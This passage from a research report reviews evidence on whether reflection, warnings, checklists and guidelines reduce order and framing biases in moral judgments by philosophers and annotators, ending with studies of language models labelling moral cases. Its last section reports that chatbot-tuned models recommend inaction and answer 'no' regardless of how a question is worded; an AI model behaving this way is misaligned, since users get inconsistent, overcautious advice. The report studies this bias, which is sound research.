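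People told to reflect spent about twice as long on the trolley cases, with a median of 98 seconds instead of 49 on the first and 66 instead of 34 on the second. They were also less likely to rate the two cases the same (39%, compared with 54% of those without the instruction). But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that reflection had reduced the effect of order or wording.

### A general shift in moral verdicts

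Reflection therefore produced a general shift. Order bias in this experiment is the gap between people who saw Switch first and people who saw it second in the share who rated the two scenarios the same. Over the whole study, that gap was 21 points for Push and Switch (24% and 45%) and 24 points for Drop and Switch (46% and 70%). The table below uses the real averages for the two groups, but the split by order is invented to show what an unchanged gap looks like.

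| | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Switch second | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 43% | 65% | 54% | 22 points |
| Instruction to reflect | 28% | 50% | 39% | 22 points |

Whether an average of 39% is better than one of 54% depends on whether the two acts really differ, which is what the philosophers were arguing about.

Most of the change came from harsher ratings of the person who sacrifices someone as a means. People who had reflected rated Drop clearly worse and Push slightly worse, but their ratings of Switch did not reliably change. Asking people to consider a case's "different moral dimensions" may have led them to notice a difference they would otherwise have missed. If annotators respond the same way, a guideline that asks them to reflect will make some labels harsher without reducing the effect of queue order.

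How much a finding of no reduction tells us depends on the study's chance of detecting one. Schwitzgebel and Cushman calculated that their analysis had a 95% chance of detecting an interaction (a difference between groups in how strongly order affected them) with an odds ratio of 1.23. Given how they coded their variables, that corresponds roughly to an order gap of 32 percentage points without the instruction and 13 with it. If reflection had cut the gap by only a quarter, the analysis would probably not have detected it.

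The test of wording was more sensitive because the wording effect was larger to begin with. By the same rough calculation, the researchers would almost certainly have detected a reduction of about a third. The results therefore make a large benefit unlikely for both biases, but a small one is still possible.

Nobody knows what the participants thought about while they waited. The instruction and the compulsory delay account for some of the extra time, and the researchers did not ask anyone to write down an argument or a different wording. Requiring people to give contrary reasons, as the car experts had to, might have had more effect, although the 2012 results suggest that people can adjust their reasons to fit their verdict.

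### People who already know the cases

The philosopher Regina Rini found the 2012 results puzzling because philosophers who already know the trolley problem should remember their old answers, and the order of the questions can't change what they remember. If you asked Peter Singer whether it is consistent to save a child drowning in front of you and give nothing to relieve global poverty, he would give his usual answer without working it out again, because he has written about the question for more than forty years.

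Rini suggested that the philosophers who showed the effect may never have settled on an answer, or that their reactions may have varied from one occasion to the next. Either would do little harm as long as those philosophers didn't also claim that their intuitions were reliable.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed their 2015 study partly to test whether familiarity, expertise or a stable opinion reduces order effects in moral judgments. Among the philosophers, 77% said they were familiar with trolley problems and the Doctrine of the Double Effect, 40% said they'd had a stable opinion on them before the experiment, and 20% claimed expertise. None of these groups showed smaller order effects than other philosophers.

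Professors specialising in ethics were, if anything, more affected by the order of the cases. When Switch came first, 26% of them rated the two cases the same, compared with 56% when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The difference between the groups just missed statistical significance, and the researchers made many such comparisons, so ethicists are probably no more affected than their colleagues.

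Schwitzgebel (2015) concludes that philosophers largely can't tell whether their own views are stable. Rini is not convinced, because few professionals like to describe their opinions as unstable, and some may have given the more flattering answer. She would rather test philosophers who rely on particular intuitions in their published work and believe those intuitions to be reliable. The self-reports are still useful for a labelling project, which can easily ask annotators whether they have firm views on a type of case. On this evidence, their answers would not identify the annotators whose labels are safe from order effects.

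When experiments showed that ordinary people's intuitions vary with irrelevant features, many philosophers replied that the experimenters had tested the wrong people, because philosophical training should protect against such effects. This reply is known as the expertise defence. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested it more broadly, in a large online experiment that gave moral philosophers and laypeople the same five moral scenarios. The experiment covered five kinds of framing, including the wording of disasters.

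In one scenario, a man named Carl sees a shark heading for five swimmers. He can make a noise to draw it away, but it will then kill a fisherman swimming between them. Some participants rated whether Carl should make a noise that will result in the five "being saved". Others rated whether he should make a noise that will result in the fisherman "being killed". The wording had a significant effect on laypeople's ratings but not on philosophers'.

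Across all five scenarios, wording influenced both groups. The effect was somewhat larger among laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. The disaster wording clearly influenced philosophers, even though it is the best known of the five effects and the one they were most likely to have read about. In the discussion below their article, Horvath and Wiegmann accept that the result for the shark case would not survive a correction for the number of effects they tested.

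They think experts may have an advantage on some biases, but nobody can predict which ones without running the experiment. A project that wants to hire ethicists because they resist framing would have to test them on the kinds of cases it labels.

An earlier result now looks doubtful. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, used a story in which a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers but will release the others if a visitor kills one of them. The visitor was "you" in one version and a man called Jim in the other. Among undergraduates, 53% of those who read about Jim thought he was obliged to shoot, while 19% of those who read about themselves thought they were. Philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 9% for Jim and 36% for themselves. Horvath and Wiegmann tested for this kind of bias with far more statistical power, found no effect in either group, and point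 to another failed replication. Tobia and colleagues had surveyed only 102 people with this story, so small samples may explain their result.

### A lesson about identified victims

Schwitzgebel and Cushman told people to reflect without telling them about any particular bias. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) instead taught people about one bias in a real moral choice and measured how much money they donated.

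The bias was the identified victim effect, the tendency to give more to one particular person in need than to many people described in statistics. In 1987, the public sent more than $700,000 to help "Baby Jessica", a child who had fallen into a well in Texas. People rarely respond this way to the thousands of children who will die in car accidents in the coming year.

The researchers approached 121 people sitting alone in a university student centre in Pennsylvania and paid them $5 for an unrelated survey. Each person then got a letter with a request to give some of the money to Save the Children, and put any donation in a sealed envelope. Some letters had a picture and short description of a little girl, and others gave statistics about starvation in Africa. Half the participants first read a short passage saying that people react more strongly to specific people with problems than to statistics,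 with Baby Jessica as the example.

| Average donation | Statistics | The little girl | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $1.17 | $2.83 | $1.66 |
| Lesson about the bias | $1.26 | $1.36 | $0.10 |

People who had read the lesson treated the girl and the statistics nearly alike, so it worked almost perfectly by the standard of the paired-frame test. But they became consistent by giving less to the girl, and the average donation fell from $2.00 to $1.31. Small and colleagues had predicted this because they thought analytical thinking can suppress the sympathy that the girl's picture stirs up, but doesn't create sympathy for statistics, which stir up little to begin with. They concluded that "insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness", a line that The Psychologist quoted.

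Small and colleagues point out that there is no correct sum to give to a person in need, so nobody can say that the people who had read the lesson gave the wrong amount. The bias lies only in the inconsistency, not in giving too much to one victim or too little to many. A person could have corrected it by giving $2.83 in both cases. A guideline that requires annotators to be consistent also leaves open which of their two verdicts they should change, and they may all change the same one.

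The researchers also asked people how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt. The lesson made no significant difference to these ratings. The correlation between feelings and donations was 0.55 among people who saw the girl without the lesson, and between 0.33 and 0.39 in the other three groups. Perhaps people who had read the lesson still felt for the girl but relied less on that feeling when deciding how much to give. With about thirty people in each group, though, the difference between the correlations could easily be due to chance.

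Some people may have taken "react more strongly" to mean "react too strongly" and given less to please the researchers. To test this, Small and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 99 people read a lesson. Half read that people react more to specific victims, and half read that people react less to statistics. The researchers report that this ruled out the explanation. In two further experiments they tried gentler methods, such as putting the statistics next to the girl's story or encouraging a calculating frame of mind, and reported the same pattern across the series.

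Later evidence has undermined the identified victim effect, which was the starting point for this work. FORRT's public record of replications lists one attempt to repeat *Sympathy and callousness*, by Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman in 2024, as a failure. They found no support for the effect. The type of victim accounted for about 6% of the variation in donations in the original experiment, but for none in the replication, or at most 0.3% allowing for chance. A 2005 experiment by Kogut and Ritov, which Small and colleagues cite as support for the effect, also failed to replicate with about 2,000 people online.

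If people don't give more to an identified victim, there was no gap for the lesson to close. The $2.83 average came from a group of about thirty people and may have been high by chance. It is still plausible that people correct more in one direction than the other, as the students who judged Thomas did, but the donations are now weak evidence for it.

### Whether the swayed verdicts are mistakes

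All of these studies treat it as an error when a verdict changes with order or wording. Some critics think some of these changes are reasonable. If they are right, a method that doesn't remove those changes may not have failed.

The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood argue that an order effect can result from learning. Someone who sees Push before Switch might realise that killing one person to save five is more serious than she had thought, and rate Switch accordingly. Horne and Livengood would count an order effect as genuine only if it appears when people give their verdicts after seeing all the cases.

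Schwitzgebel replies that professional philosophers are unlikely to learn anything important about the trolley problem from a short questionnaire. He adds that the question about the Doctrine of the Double Effect came after all the cases and still showed an order effect, which meets his critics' own standard. But the 2015 study did not reproduce that result. Among philosophers who saw Switch first, 59% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 62% of the rest. Only 66 philosophers were in a condition similar to the original, which is too few to show whether the earlier result was wrong. This part of his reply therefore depends on a single study.

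The learning explanation is more plausible for annotators than for philosophers. A crowd worker who has never seen a trolley problem might learn something from the first one. A project could test this by letting annotators revise their scores after seeing the whole batch. If annotators who saw the cases in different orders then agree, the early differences probably came from learning. If they still disagree, the order itself is influencing them.

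The psychologist David Mandel defended framing effects in 2014, arguing that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die". In ordinary speech, someone who says she has $20 for the taxi isn't denying that she has $25.

On this reading, the two versions of the disease problem describe different programs. If the numbers are exact, Program A saves 200 of the 800 people for certain and Program B saves 200 on average, so the two are equal in expected lives saved. If "200 will be saved" means at least 200, Program A is probably better than Program B. If "600 will die" means at least 600, Program A is probably worse. It is then sensible to choose Program A in the first version and Program B in the second.

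Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that if people were responding to the meaning of the words, the wording should have affected judgments about the second disaster as much as those about the first, but its effect was weaker. They add that experts, who presumably know the numbers are meant to be exact, should have shown smaller effects than other people, but did not.

The first reply is only partly convincing. A person could read "will be saved" in Mandel's way and also feel some pressure to choose the same kind of program twice, which would weaken the effect the second time. The second reply depends on what the experts had in mind, and nobody asked them. The researchers leave open that the effects may be rational in other ways. A project can avoid the dispute by writing "exactly 200 will be saved and exactly 600 will die" in its cases.

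A reader of Horvath and Wiegmann's article made a similar objection about the shark. Actions aimed at saving people are usually good and actions aimed at killing are usually bad, so the words "saved" and "killed" carry moral information in most situations, even if they carry none here. The reply was that this is probably right, and that the wording may trigger a good rule of thumb in a case where it doesn't apply. Annotators would still be wrong about Carl, but telling them to ignore such words everywhere could make them worse at judging ordinary cases, where the words often reflect what the person was trying to do.

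Outcomes are harder still, because of the problem of moral luck. When different people judge two drunk drivers who took the same risk, they put more blame on the one who killed a child. Much of the difference seems to arise because knowing about the death makes an accident seem more likely, so the driver seems more negligent. Even someone who accepts moral luck should see that belief as a mistake, since the risk was the same.

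This suggests dividing the outcome effect into a part that comes from hindsight and a part that annotators may be entitled to. Warnings do little against hindsight, but stating the odds in the case itself might help, because annotators would no longer have to infer how dangerous the drive was from the child's death. If they still blame the two drivers differently, the remaining difference is closer to a moral view about luck.

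### Why training may carry over less well

Sellier and colleagues found that training with a game about missing persons carried over somewhat to a decision about a racing car, but both tasks had a logical structure that students could learn to recognise. Moral cases have less structure of this kind.

One obstacle is the lack of feedback. A player of the Terry Hughes game sees results that prove a judgment wrong, but a philosopher who judges Switch wrongly, if that is possible, never does. Andow (2015), in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, argues instead that philosophers do get enough feedback on the quality of their intuitions. Colleagues do object to intuitions that strike them as odd, but if they have all met the cases in the same order or wording, they will find the shared mistake normal.

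The lack of an answer key also limits what a trainer can teach. Tobia and colleagues observe that most of philosophers' preferred methods for checking moral claims depend on moral intuitions, which are the judgments in doubt. A trainer could copy the critical thinking class and hold annotators to a rule they had accepted on an easy case, but that works only if the rule doesn't change when the cases get harder. In the 2015 study, the principles philosophers endorsed varied with which other trolley case they had seen. Among those who had judged Drop, 32% said that harming someone face to face was morally better than harming them at a distance, compared with 22% of those who had judged Push. An earlier case may likewise have influenced the principles that a trainer holds annotators to.

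The third obstacle is that people care about their moral verdicts. Someone who changes her verdict on abortion or capital punishment may have to explain herself to her family or church, which she wouldn't have to do after revising an estimate of the number of doctors in a town. In a 1979 experiment, students who read studies of the death penalty became more convinced of their own side.

This kind of loyalty can't explain the trolley results, because few people belong to a group defined by its view of trolley problems. Reflection did not reduce the effects of order and wording even where people had little at stake. On cases that divide annotators by politics or religion, reflection would have to overcome both those effects and the annotators' group loyalties.

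Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that efforts to reduce bias might work better if they changed how choices are presented, or trained people with feedback and social support. For moral labels, changing the presentation is easier. If a project shuffles the queue separately for each annotator, Switch will follow Push for some and come before it for others, and its average score will fall between 3.2 and 4.2. Each annotator will be as biased as before, but the label will no longer depend on a single order.

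## Putting debiasing advice in annotators' guidelines

Shuffling each annotator's queue averages out order effects, but it doesn't remove the effect of a loaded verb that every annotator reads. A project that can't rewrite all its cases may prefer to advise its annotators in the guidelines they already have to read. The experiments described so far mostly took place in laboratories, classrooms and public places. Much less evidence comes from annotation work, where people label hundreds of items for pay, and some of the most detailed writing on debiasing annotators consists of proposals.

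### Advice before, during and after labelling

Chien-Ju Ho and Ming Yin made one such proposal in *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021), a collection of short papers about bias in crowdsourced data. They trace many biases to fast, automatic thinking, which takes over more easily when people are tired or overloaded. Debiasing should therefore make annotators stop and think, and a project can try this at three points. The moral examples in the table are invented.

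| Stage | What Ho and Yin suggest | A version for moral cases |
|---|---|---|
| Before labelling | Tell annotators about their biases; offer short breaks or meditation | A paragraph saying that the wording of a case can sway a verdict |
| During labelling | A checklist or if-then rules for thinking a case through | "If the text insults somebody, ask what he did before you score him" |
| After each label | Rival explanations, feedback, or talking to other annotators | The annotator sees her score beside a neutral wording and may change it |

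The timing of a consider-the-opposite instruction probably matters a good deal. An annotator can't argue against her first impression before she has one, so an instruction that she reads once, at the start, comes too early. A question under each case comes at the right moment but takes time on every case. Warnings did little wherever researchers put them. In the experiment with ID numbers, even students who read a warning after giving their estimate revised it only part of the way.

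Ho and Yin did not test any of these suggestions. They recommend choosing a few tasks that reliably produce biased labels, adapting the debiasing methods to each, and running randomised trials on crowdsourcing platforms. The trials should measure how much money and time the methods take and how much burnout they cause, as well as how much bias they remove.

They also write down the choice that a project faces. Let d₁, …, d_T be the debiasing methods it uses at successive steps, S(d) the labels it collects with method d, c(d) the cost of that method, and B the budget. L is a loss, a number that grows as the labels get worse. The project should choose the methods that

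minimise L(S(d₁), …, S(d_T)) subject to c(d₁) + … + c(d_T) ≤ B.

On a fixed budget, adding a reflection step means fewer annotators per case. Suppose a project can pay for 25 hours of work on 1,000 cases. At 30 seconds a judgment, it gets three annotators per case. If reflection adds 15 seconds, it gets only two, and the random error in the average score grows by about 22%. The tradeoff is worthwhile if reflection shrinks a large shared bias, which extra annotators would never average out. But reflection had no detectable effect on the philosophers' bias, and if it doesn't reduce the annotators' bias either, the labels will be worse.

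The loss L is harder to define because it usually depends on the true labels, which the project does not have. Ho and Yin point to statistical methods that estimate the true labels and the errors in the data together. These methods often assume that annotators judge independently, which may not hold when they share an instruction. If a warning makes all the annotators more lenient in the same way, their agreement will look like accuracy. Disputed moral cases have no true labels to estimate, so L would have to be something else, such as the average difference between the labels given to two wordings of the same case. Ho and Yin accept that definitions of bias conflict and want the people affected by the data to help choose the goal.

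### A checklist for whoever designs the task

Some advice is better given to the people running a project than to its annotators. The checklist by Draws and colleagues, adapted from a 2011 checklist for business decisions, has twelve questions for the person who sets up a labelling task. Five concern pay, the length of the task, and whether workers know what the task involves and can do it well. The other seven concern how workers read the items. The researchers' example is finding paella pans in a list of products, but these questions carry over easily to moral cases.

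| Bias | What the designer asks | Invented moral example |
|---|---|---|
| Affect heuristic | Could liking an item sway the worker? | She excuses a lie because its narrator is funny |
| Groupthink | Does the task reveal other people's judgments? | The screen shows that four colleagues chose "wrong" |
| Salience bias | Does some information stand out too much? | One gory detail dominates a long case |
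| Confirmation bias | Do workers arrive with preconceptions? | She expects landlords to be greedy |
| Availability bias | Will the item call up stereotypes? | A wallet goes missing and a teenager is nearby |
| Anchoring effect | Could one reference point weigh too heavily? | After a murder, every other case seems minor |
| Halo effect | Could irrelevant information matter? | A tax cheat is also a champion swimmer |

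The list does not name framing effects, omission bias or outcome bias, which are among the most important biases for moral labels. Draws and colleagues say it is unlikely to be complete and keep it online so that others can add to it. A moral labelling project could start by adding those three.

The researchers reviewed 27 studies from conference papers and could not rule out salience bias in 93% of them, the anchoring effect in 81% or the halo effect in 78%. Only eight of the papers discussed any such bias. The percentages show how many studies had task designs that might have allowed each bias, and do not measure how often workers were biased.

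In a case study, the researchers used the checklist on their own task. Workers had to rate search results about debated questions, such as whether zoos should exist, from strongly opposing to strongly supporting. The checklist led the researchers to suspect confirmation bias, anchoring and a halo effect, so they ran a pilot with 109 workers and 643 search results on two topics, and asked the workers for their own opinions.

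The workers agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Workers who supported a position tended to find more support for it in the search results (a correlation of 0.27), and a worker's first rating correlated with the average of the rest (0.31). The researchers found no sign of a halo effect. They then made several changes at once, keeping only search results that took a clear stance, hiring workers with better records, admitting workers from more countries, and covering nine topics. In the second round, with 56 workers, alpha rose to 0.79 and both correlations fell close to zero.

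The improvement is large, but it is unclear which change caused it. The better workers may have been less biased, or the clearer items may have left less room for bias. The researchers suspected that ambiguous items were the main source of trouble. The evidence that the biases had gone was also modest, because the data from the second round fitted "no bias" only two to three times better than "some bias". The anchoring in the pilot may also have another explanation. Each worker saw results on only one topic, so if the pages about zoos were generally more favourable than those about social media, first and later ratings would match without any anchoring.

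No worker in either round got advice about bias. The checklist is a way of finding problems, and the case study doesn't show whether a sentence in the guideline would have fixed any of them. Moral projects could copy its remedy of dropping ambiguous items, much as the ETHICS dataset leaves out divisive scenarios, but this removes the cases on which the wording probably matters most.

### Setting one's opinion aside

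*LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, by Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, describes a task in which crowd workers' opinions should not matter. For each of ten controversial topics, such as abortion and capital punishment, workers read two opinionated statements in favour of a position and two against it. They followed written rules with examples to label each statement "biased" or "neutral", or chose "I don't know". Afterwards they said how far they agreed with the position. The researchers expected workers to see their own side's slanted language as neutral, so that an opponent of legal abortion would be more likely to label a statement calling abortion murder "neutral".

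They planned to work next on reducing the bias, and suggested balancing workers with different opinions, making workers aware of their own biases, and giving less weight to strongly biased workers. They returned to the problem in *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (2019). Draws and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that workers' attitudes can affect their labels, and as a study of how to prevent confirmation bias in judgments on debated topics.

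Reminding workers of their own bias is more likely to help in this task than warning people about an arbitrary number was. Workers know what they think about abortion, so they can guess which way they are likely to err, and they can check their labels against written rules. Someone who favours a statement can recheck whether its words meet the definition of biased language.

Moral labelling usually has neither advantage. The project is often paying for the worker's own opinion, and a worker reminded to set it aside can only report what she thinks is expected. The reminder makes sense when a project wants annotators to apply a written policy, such as a platform's rules on harassment, because their own opinions would interfere.

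A project could instead ask workers to judge as they think other people would. This might reduce the influence of personal feeling, but it has a more serious side effect, because workers then predict other people's moral judgments instead of giving their own. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of annotators think breaking a promise to a dying friend is wrong and 40% think it is acceptable. If they all know roughly where the majority stands, they will all answer "wrong" when asked what most people would say. The soft label goes from 0.6 to 1.0, and the data no longer show a real disagreement. If they misjudge the majority, the label is false.

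Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach in *Label from Somewhere*. They invite crowd workers to reflect on how their social position shapes their labels, and they collect these reflections along with the labels. For example, a tenant who has faced eviction would say so and score the landlord as she sees fit. Her reflection gives people who use the data a reason for some of the disagreement in it, but it doesn't reduce the bias that a paired-frame test measures, since she may still be harsher on a landlord who "squeezed" than on one who "raised".

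### A note about dialect

In a 2019 paper, Maarten Sap and colleagues tested whether a short note can change labels. They asked crowd workers to judge whether tweets in African American English were offensive. Workers who saw a note drawing their attention to the dialect called the tweets offensive less often.

In *Blind Spots and Biases*, Gautam and Srinath (2024) describe annotators who mistake harmless banter for hate speech because they don't know how the speaker's community talks. A worker who reads a friendly greeting as a slur has misunderstood the tweet, and a note about the dialect helps her correct the mistake.

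There are at least two less flattering explanations. The note may change the question from whether a tweet would offend people in general to whether it would offend people who speak the dialect. Both questions are sensible, and the same tweet can get a different honest answer to each. Or the note may make workers reluctant to criticise anyone they take to be Black. They would then label fewer of those people's tweets "offensive" in general, including tweets that are abusive in any dialect.

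A fall in "offensive" labels fits all three explanations. Researchers could tell them apart by including tweets in the same dialect that its own speakers consider abusive. If the note reduces "offensive" labels on banter but not on abuse, it has improved annotators' reading of the tweets. The critical thinking class was tested the same way, and ratings fell for unsound arguments but not for sound ones. Asking the dialect's speakers which tweets are abusive also avoids treating the majority's judgment as the standard. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) points out that "bias" can mean either distance from the average label or prejudice against a group, and that an annotator may be far from the average because she belongs to that group. It also cites a study in which practitioners could not distinguish minority opinions from noise.

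The note also differs from a debiasing instruction by adding a fact about the tweet. Joseph, Friedland and colleagues found that annotators judging the political stance of tweets gave noisy and uncertain labels when they had too little context, while context that was too strong could outweigh other information. For moral cases, "the narrator is writing in her second language" is context, and "people judge clumsy writers too harshly" is a warning. If both change the labels by the same amount, the context may still be the better choice, because annotators don't have to guess how much to correct.

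### Teaching raters to avoid errors

Organisations faced a version of this problem long before anyone labelled data for AI. Managers who rate their staff tend to be too generous (a leniency error) or to let one good quality raise the scores for all the others (a halo error). Trainers used to describe these errors and teach managers to avoid them.

John Bernardin and Earl Pence tested this training in 1980. It changed the spread of the scores as the trainers wanted, but it could also make the ratings less accurate. An invented example shows why. Two employees have true scores for punctuality, accuracy and courtesy on a scale from 1 to 7.

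| | Ana (punctual, accurate, courteous) | Ben (punctual, accurate, courteous) | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 3, 5 | – |
| Untrained rater | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 5, 6 | 3 points |
| Rater trained to avoid errors | 6, 4, 3 | 5, 3, 4 | 7 points |

The untrained rater gives Ben higher scores on other qualities because he is punctual. The trained rater has learned to distrust high scores and similar scores, so he lowers them and spreads them out. This corrects Ben's accuracy score but makes Ana's scores wrong, because she really is good at everything. A trainer who looked only at the spread of scores would think the training had worked.

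The students who read a false warning about ID numbers adjusted for an error they had not made. A warning in the guidelines that annotators tend to overuse the ends of the scale, or let one bad feature of an act affect how they judge the rest of it, could have the same effect. Someone who scores a case separately for harm, dishonesty and disrespect would learn to give three different numbers, even for a fraud that is bad on all three.

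Frame-of-reference training gives raters a standard to score against instead of a list of mistakes to avoid. The trainer explains what each quality means, describes behaviour that deserves a high, middling or low score, has the raters practise on examples, and explains where their scores differ from those of experts. Meta-analyses have found that this training improves accuracy. Raters learn what to look at, so they don't need to know which way their own errors tend to go.

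This training is harder to justify for moral labels because somebody has to supply the standard. In these studies, accuracy mostly means agreement with scores that experts set in advance, and the training teaches people to match those scores. If a trainer taught annotators to score breaking a promise 3 and theft 5, their labels would become more "accurate" in the same sense, because they had adopted the trainer's morality. This is acceptable in a project that applies a written policy, since the policy is the standard. In a project meant to find out what people think, the training would replace the views being studied.

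Training could still teach the parts of the standard that have no moral content. The trainer could show what counts as adding a fact to a case, or give two wordings of one event and explain that the facts are the same. Annotators would practise summarising who did what, what they knew and who was harmed. The trainer would give feedback on these summaries, since they can be right or wrong, but would not correct the scores annotators then give the act.

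### Jurors, managers and doctors

Jurors are closer to moral annotators than managers are, because they decide whether somebody is to blame from other people's accounts. Two of the 38 studies in a systematic review, *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements* (2025), tested instructions about implicit bias and orientation videos with mock jurors. Implicit bias here means automatic associations with a person's race, sex, age or similar features. Jurors who got the instructions talked about bias more when they deliberated, but the disparities in their verdicts did not change, and in some cases the instructions encouraged jurors to overcorrect.

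Reviewers on a labelling project who read the annotators' written reasons could easily misinterpret a result like this. They would see bias mentioned more often and conclude that the annotators had followed the advice, even though the labels were as skewed as before.

Other short prompts in the review worked better. An on-screen reminder that age can bias evaluation drew the attention of people rating job applicants to relevant skills, and it narrowed or closed the gap between older and younger applicants. Brief warnings about age bias also removed the penalty for older people in two studies of appraisal and hiring. In a study of school discipline, teachers who had to pause and plan before acting referred fewer Black students for punishment. But only three of the nine studies of prompts at the moment of decision showed a clear reduction in bias across the whole sample.

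The reviewers think weak results came from prompts that gave no clear guidance and from experiments with no disparity to remove. The first explanation fits the evidence on considering the opposite, where a specific question about a price worked and a general strategy for judging a suspect did not. The applicants' age was also visible, and the direction of age bias is known, so the raters could tell when a correction might be due. An annotator can tell whether the person in a case is old more easily than whether a verb has annoyed her.

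In the review, 14 of 18 studies that changed the procedure or the information on display had strong effects, compared with seven of 18 that tried to change how individuals think. This difference is less impressive because seven of the 14 strong results come from a single article, about displaying job candidates in groups so that people spread their choices across the groups. Another article contributed three studies of longer shortlists, which included more women but did not change who got the job. Most of the 38 studies also used simplified tasks, and only six checked whether the effect lasted. The review excluded biases such as anchoring and confirmation bias, so it offers no direct evidence about them.

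Some of the procedures are still worth borrowing. Detailed grading criteria removed racial disparities in one study of schoolwork. In a hiring study, asking evaluators to weight each criterion before they saw any applications removed the preference that male raters usually showed for one gender.

An annotator could make the same kind of commitment about the feature suspected of biasing her labels. Before her first case, the project would ask her whether a risky act is worse when it happens to end badly. If she says no but her labels then follow the outcomes, she has broken her own rule, and the project can show her the cases. If she says yes, the project has no reason to correct her. The question has to come first because the philosophers' answers about principles sometimes depended on the cases they had just seen.

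The answer form can also let annotators decline to choose. Ahmadzadeh, Adhyapak and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery*, recommend an extra category such as "uncertain", since people who have to choose between two classes may pick at random or follow their bias. They base this advice on running a large image project and did not test it in an experiment. In moral work, an option such as "the text doesn't give enough information" would spare annotators from inventing a motive for the landlord. A general "unsure" option is riskier, because many people would use it for the hardest cases, leaving the project with labels for the easy ones.

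### Guidelines already in use

Guidelines for moral data already include advice that resembles debiasing, such as the rule against adding facts to ETHICS items and the advice against stereotypes for the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus. In both projects, the advice came with other rules or training, so the quality of the labels doesn't show whether any single instruction helped.

Gautam and Srinath argue that instructions can prime workers for or against something, and that poorly designed ones make this worse. Suppose a guideline includes the warning "People are often too harsh on landlords." An annotator who had no particular view of landlords may start to excuse them. A guideline whose only examples of cruelty involve fathers could prime her in the same way. Gautam and Srinath recommend training sessions, discussions in which annotators compare their readings, and regular revision of the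 guideline as problems arise. These practices are reasonable, but they give no measurements of how much bias each one removes.

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people who label moral cases to otherwise identical guidelines with or without a debiasing passage, then compared the bias in their labels. Ho and Yin called for trials of this kind in 2021, but as of October 2026 the closest substitutes are the studies described above. Hube and colleagues studied slanted language, Sap and colleagues studied offensive tweets, and the philosophers who reflected on trolley problems were not doing paid labeling. Anyone who adds a bias warning or a request for contrary reasons to a guideline today is therefore guessing whether it will make moral labels less sensitive to wording.

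A project that can't wait for the experiment can at least measure the bias in its own labels. Surveying annotators about their prejudices is a poor way to do this. *Measuring Social Biases of Crowd Workers using Counterfactual Queries* (2020) notes that workers give answers that make them look good, and that they can tell from the questions that they are being evaluated. The paper instead uses counterfactual queries, which work like a paired-frame test inside the labeling queue. A worker labels a case and, much later, labels it again with one feature changed, such as the sex of the person in it. The paper studies prejudice against demographic groups, but the method would work equally well for measuring the effect of a loaded verb.

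Gianluca Demartini, Kevin Roitero and Stefano Mizzaro argue in the workshop proceedings that a project doesn't have to remove a bias it has measured. Their example is a search for pictures of nurses in which 870 of the first 1,000 results show women. They would display those numbers and let the user decide whether to rebalance the results, since someone studying the profession may want to see it as it is. For moral labels, this would mean publishing each score with the wording the annotator saw and the cases that came before it. Someone training a model could then average the scores across wordings, while a psychologist studying framing could keep them separate.

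## Giving the same instructions to language models that label

No published experiment seems to have tested a debiasing passage on people who label moral cases, but researchers have run similar tests on language models. Models now produce or check many of the labels that people used to, partly because models cost so little to use. Lee and colleagues got 6,570 moral verdicts from one for about $3. A project that replaces its annotators with a model can paste its old guideline, including any debiasing advice, into the prompt, but advice written for people may not work on a model.

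### A habit of answering "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave the same dilemmas to people and to models in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Dolan (2025) describes the four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The first study compared 285 Americans with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 on 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide. The models recommended inaction more often than the people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule.

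The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an everyday example in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. One wording asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on the call rather than help. Answering "no" to both means staying in the first case and leaving in the second. This is not omission bias, because leaving is an act.

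Telling the two biases apart takes four questions. With the injured deer from the start of this report, they could look like this:

| Situation | Question | Answer from omission bias | Answer from a habit of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friend waits for your word | Will you have him kill the deer? | No | No |
| The friend waits for your word | Will you leave the deer as it is? | Yes | No |
| The friend is about to kill it | Will you stop him? | No | No |
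| The friend is about to kill it | Will you let him carry on? | Yes | No |

Cheung and colleagues ran two more studies with reworded dilemmas, some from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models showed both biases again, while people's answers stayed fairly stable.

The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to look for the cause. The chatbot version had both biases. The pretrained version, which had no chatbot training, did not, and neither did Centaur, a version with extra training on data from psychology experiments. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from tuning the model towards what the company and its users considered good behaviour in a chatbot.

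If he is right, human raters are part of the cause. Someone who rates one chatbot answer at a time can't see that the chatbot would give the opposite advice if the user reversed the question, so she never penalises the inconsistency. But the evidence comes from one family of models, and a pretrained model can look unbiased just because its answers are closer to random.

### Three rates for 218 pairs of cases

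Lee and colleagues built the OMIT benchmark to measure omission bias on a larger scale. They started with 680 ambiguous dilemmas from an earlier collection, MoralChoice, and used a language model to rewrite each as a pair, like the two versions of the deer case. The person about to act in the second version is never the reader's boss, because a model might answer "no" out of deference to a boss.

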